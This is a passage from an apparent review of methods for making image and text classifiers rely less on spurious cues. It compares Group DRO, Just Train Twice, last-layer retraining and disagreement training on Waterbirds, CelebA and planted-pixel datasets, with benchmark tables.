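Kirichenko and colleagues compare the worst-group accuracy of these methods with that of their own method, last-layer retraining. The task in MultiNLI, the one dataset in the table not described earlier, is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the cue is the presence of words such as "no" and "never".

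| Method | Where it uses cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The gains came with somewhat lower accuracy on images like those in the training set. On Waterbirds, mean accuracy weighted by the size of the training groups fell from 98.1% with ordinary training to 93.5% with Group DRO.

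Neither Group DRO nor Just Train Twice helps on the original pixel dataset. Group DRO has no examples from the groups in which the pixel and the digit disagree, and Just Train Twice has no misclassified examples to upweight if its first network makes no training errors.

If the pixel were misplaced in 1% of the pictures, Just Train Twice would have 600 exceptions to find. A first network that followed the pixel would get those 600 wrong, and giving each a weight of 99 would make them count as much as the other 59,400. But LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method assumes networks learn the cue faster than the core feature. Dragutinović and colleagues' SGD network learned the digits first, so a network like it might misclassify badly written digits rather than pictures with misplaced pixels. A first network trained for too long could also memorise the exceptions.

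### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining replaces the final layer of an ordinary trained network. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the other layers fixed and fit the new one to a small held-out set in which every group is the same size. The new layer is a logistic regression on the features the network has already learned.

This works if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. On Waterbirds, a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. It could recognise the birds, but on ordinary images it often relied on the background instead.

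But the Waterbirds network had already learned about birds and other objects from ImageNet. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. When the network started from random weights and trained only on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer gave 53.9%. The high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from images that contain a cue. CelebA is better evidence, because retraining still reached 85.0% without pretraining.

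Kirichenko and colleagues also tested perfectly reliable cues on networks that started from random weights. In a five-class version of MNIST where colour always indicated the class, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% before retraining and 77.3% after. A network trained on data with no link between colour and class scored 94.5%. Some of the 77.3% may not come from training, because even random filters preserve much of a digit's shape.

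They checked for this kind of effect with pictures that had a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. For comparison, they trained networks on the top half alone and then retrained only the last layer to recognise the bottom half. These networks still scored 92.5% on other digits and 92.1% on clothes, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks.

When the top half perfectly predicted the label, networks trained on whole pictures did clearly better than networks trained on the top half alone, but only on the other digits, where they reached about 99% accuracy. On clothes and vehicles, the two did about equally well. There is little sign that the networks trained on whole pictures had learned anything specific to vehicles, and a new last layer can't use a feature that the earlier layers don't provide. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures were exceptions, retraining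 recovered the core feature well on all three datasets.

In the pixel experiments, retraining the last layer would probably work for Dragutinović and colleagues' MNIST networks, which kept the information about the digit, but it recovered little in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

The texture preference of ImageNet networks falls between these cases. Retraining only the last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs raised the share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on them raised it far more.

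Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining a model's last layer on held-out data clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the two sets were equally unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the way features cluster during training explained this, but their measurements didn't support that explanation. They got their result by varying the balance of both sets, with minority groups between 5% and 100% of the size of the majority groups.

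The improvement therefore comes mainly from the new data. Retraining the last layer takes little compute and few images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. Retraining on a held-out set in which the planted pixel still always matches the digit would not reduce the model's reliance on the pixel.

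### Training models that disagree

Another approach is to learn several rules and choose between them afterwards. In 2022, Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, and separately Yoonho Lee and colleagues, proposed training models that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled images. Yunis's method of training repeatedly with blocked weight directions is similar but uses no unlabelled images.

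Suppose the planted pixel appears in random positions in the unlabelled images. One network relies on the pixel and labels a 3 as "7". A second network must give a different answer on that image while still classifying the training images correctly, and using the digit's shape is a natural way to do both.

If the unlabelled images are ordinary digits with no pixel, the second network could fit the labelled images and disagree with the first network on the unlabelled ones without learning what a 3 looks like. It could follow the pixel when one is present and give any answer that differs from the first network's when there is none. Unlabelled images with misplaced pixels make this harder, but with ten classes, nine answers still differ from the first network's and only one of them is correct.

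Disagreement between the networks can't show which one is right, and Lin and colleagues' result implies that further analysis of the same training data can't either, so a person has to choose. This can take very little effort, because the person only needs to label images on which the networks disagree. If one network classifies digits accurately and another relies on misplaced pixels, labelling a handful of these images would almost certainly identify the accurate one.

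### Comparisons with equal tuning

Published gains can be misleading when researchers tune a new method more carefully than ordinary training. One change to the weight decay lowered the worst-group accuracy of Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds network from 74.9% to 24.1%, while last-layer retraining still reached 88.0%. On CelebA, their figure for ordinary training is about 26 points lower than that of Puli and colleagues, who used cue labels to tune the training. That difference is larger than many reported improvements. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes results for competing methods from their original papers where possible, so such differences remain.

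Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned each method separately on each of seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They conclude that many methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. The table gives some of their results for Waterbirds, averaged over five runs. In the last column, a higher score means that accuracy on each type of bird depends less on the background, and the maximum is 100.

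| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worse background | Evenness across backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.63% | 84.20% | 66.53 |
| RandAugment | 86.09% | 84.52% | 68.99 |
| Group DRO | 85.46% | 84.45% | 67.31 |
| Mixup | 87.67% | 85.99% | 81.42 |
| Resampling | 87.35% | 84.85% | 90.87 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.83% | 89.09% | 97.79 |

The middle column uses groups based only on the background, so it isn't comparable with the usual worst-group accuracy. A network can be about equally accurate on both backgrounds and still misclassify many mismatched birds. The last column is more informative. It shows that last-layer retraining removed nearly all of the dependence on the background, while Group DRO hardly changed it. If Group DRO also used background-only groups during training, then training put little extra weight on the mismatched birds, which may explain why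 it did so much worse here than in earlier work.

The ranking changes across the seven datasets, most of which concern differences between groups of people rather than planted cues. Tan and colleagues report that, on the test data, RandAugment improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets, last-layer retraining on two, and Group DRO on one. RandAugment is therefore a sensible first step for improving general accuracy, but on Waterbirds it did little to reduce the model's reliance on the background.

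Choosing a method's settings also requires information about the cue. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tunes every method it compares by random search, and notes that all of them use group labels to select the final model, even those designed to train without group labels. If the validation set also contained the planted pixel, nearly every candidate would get a perfect score. Distinguishing a successful remedy from a failed one would require at least a few pictures with the pixel missing or misplaced.
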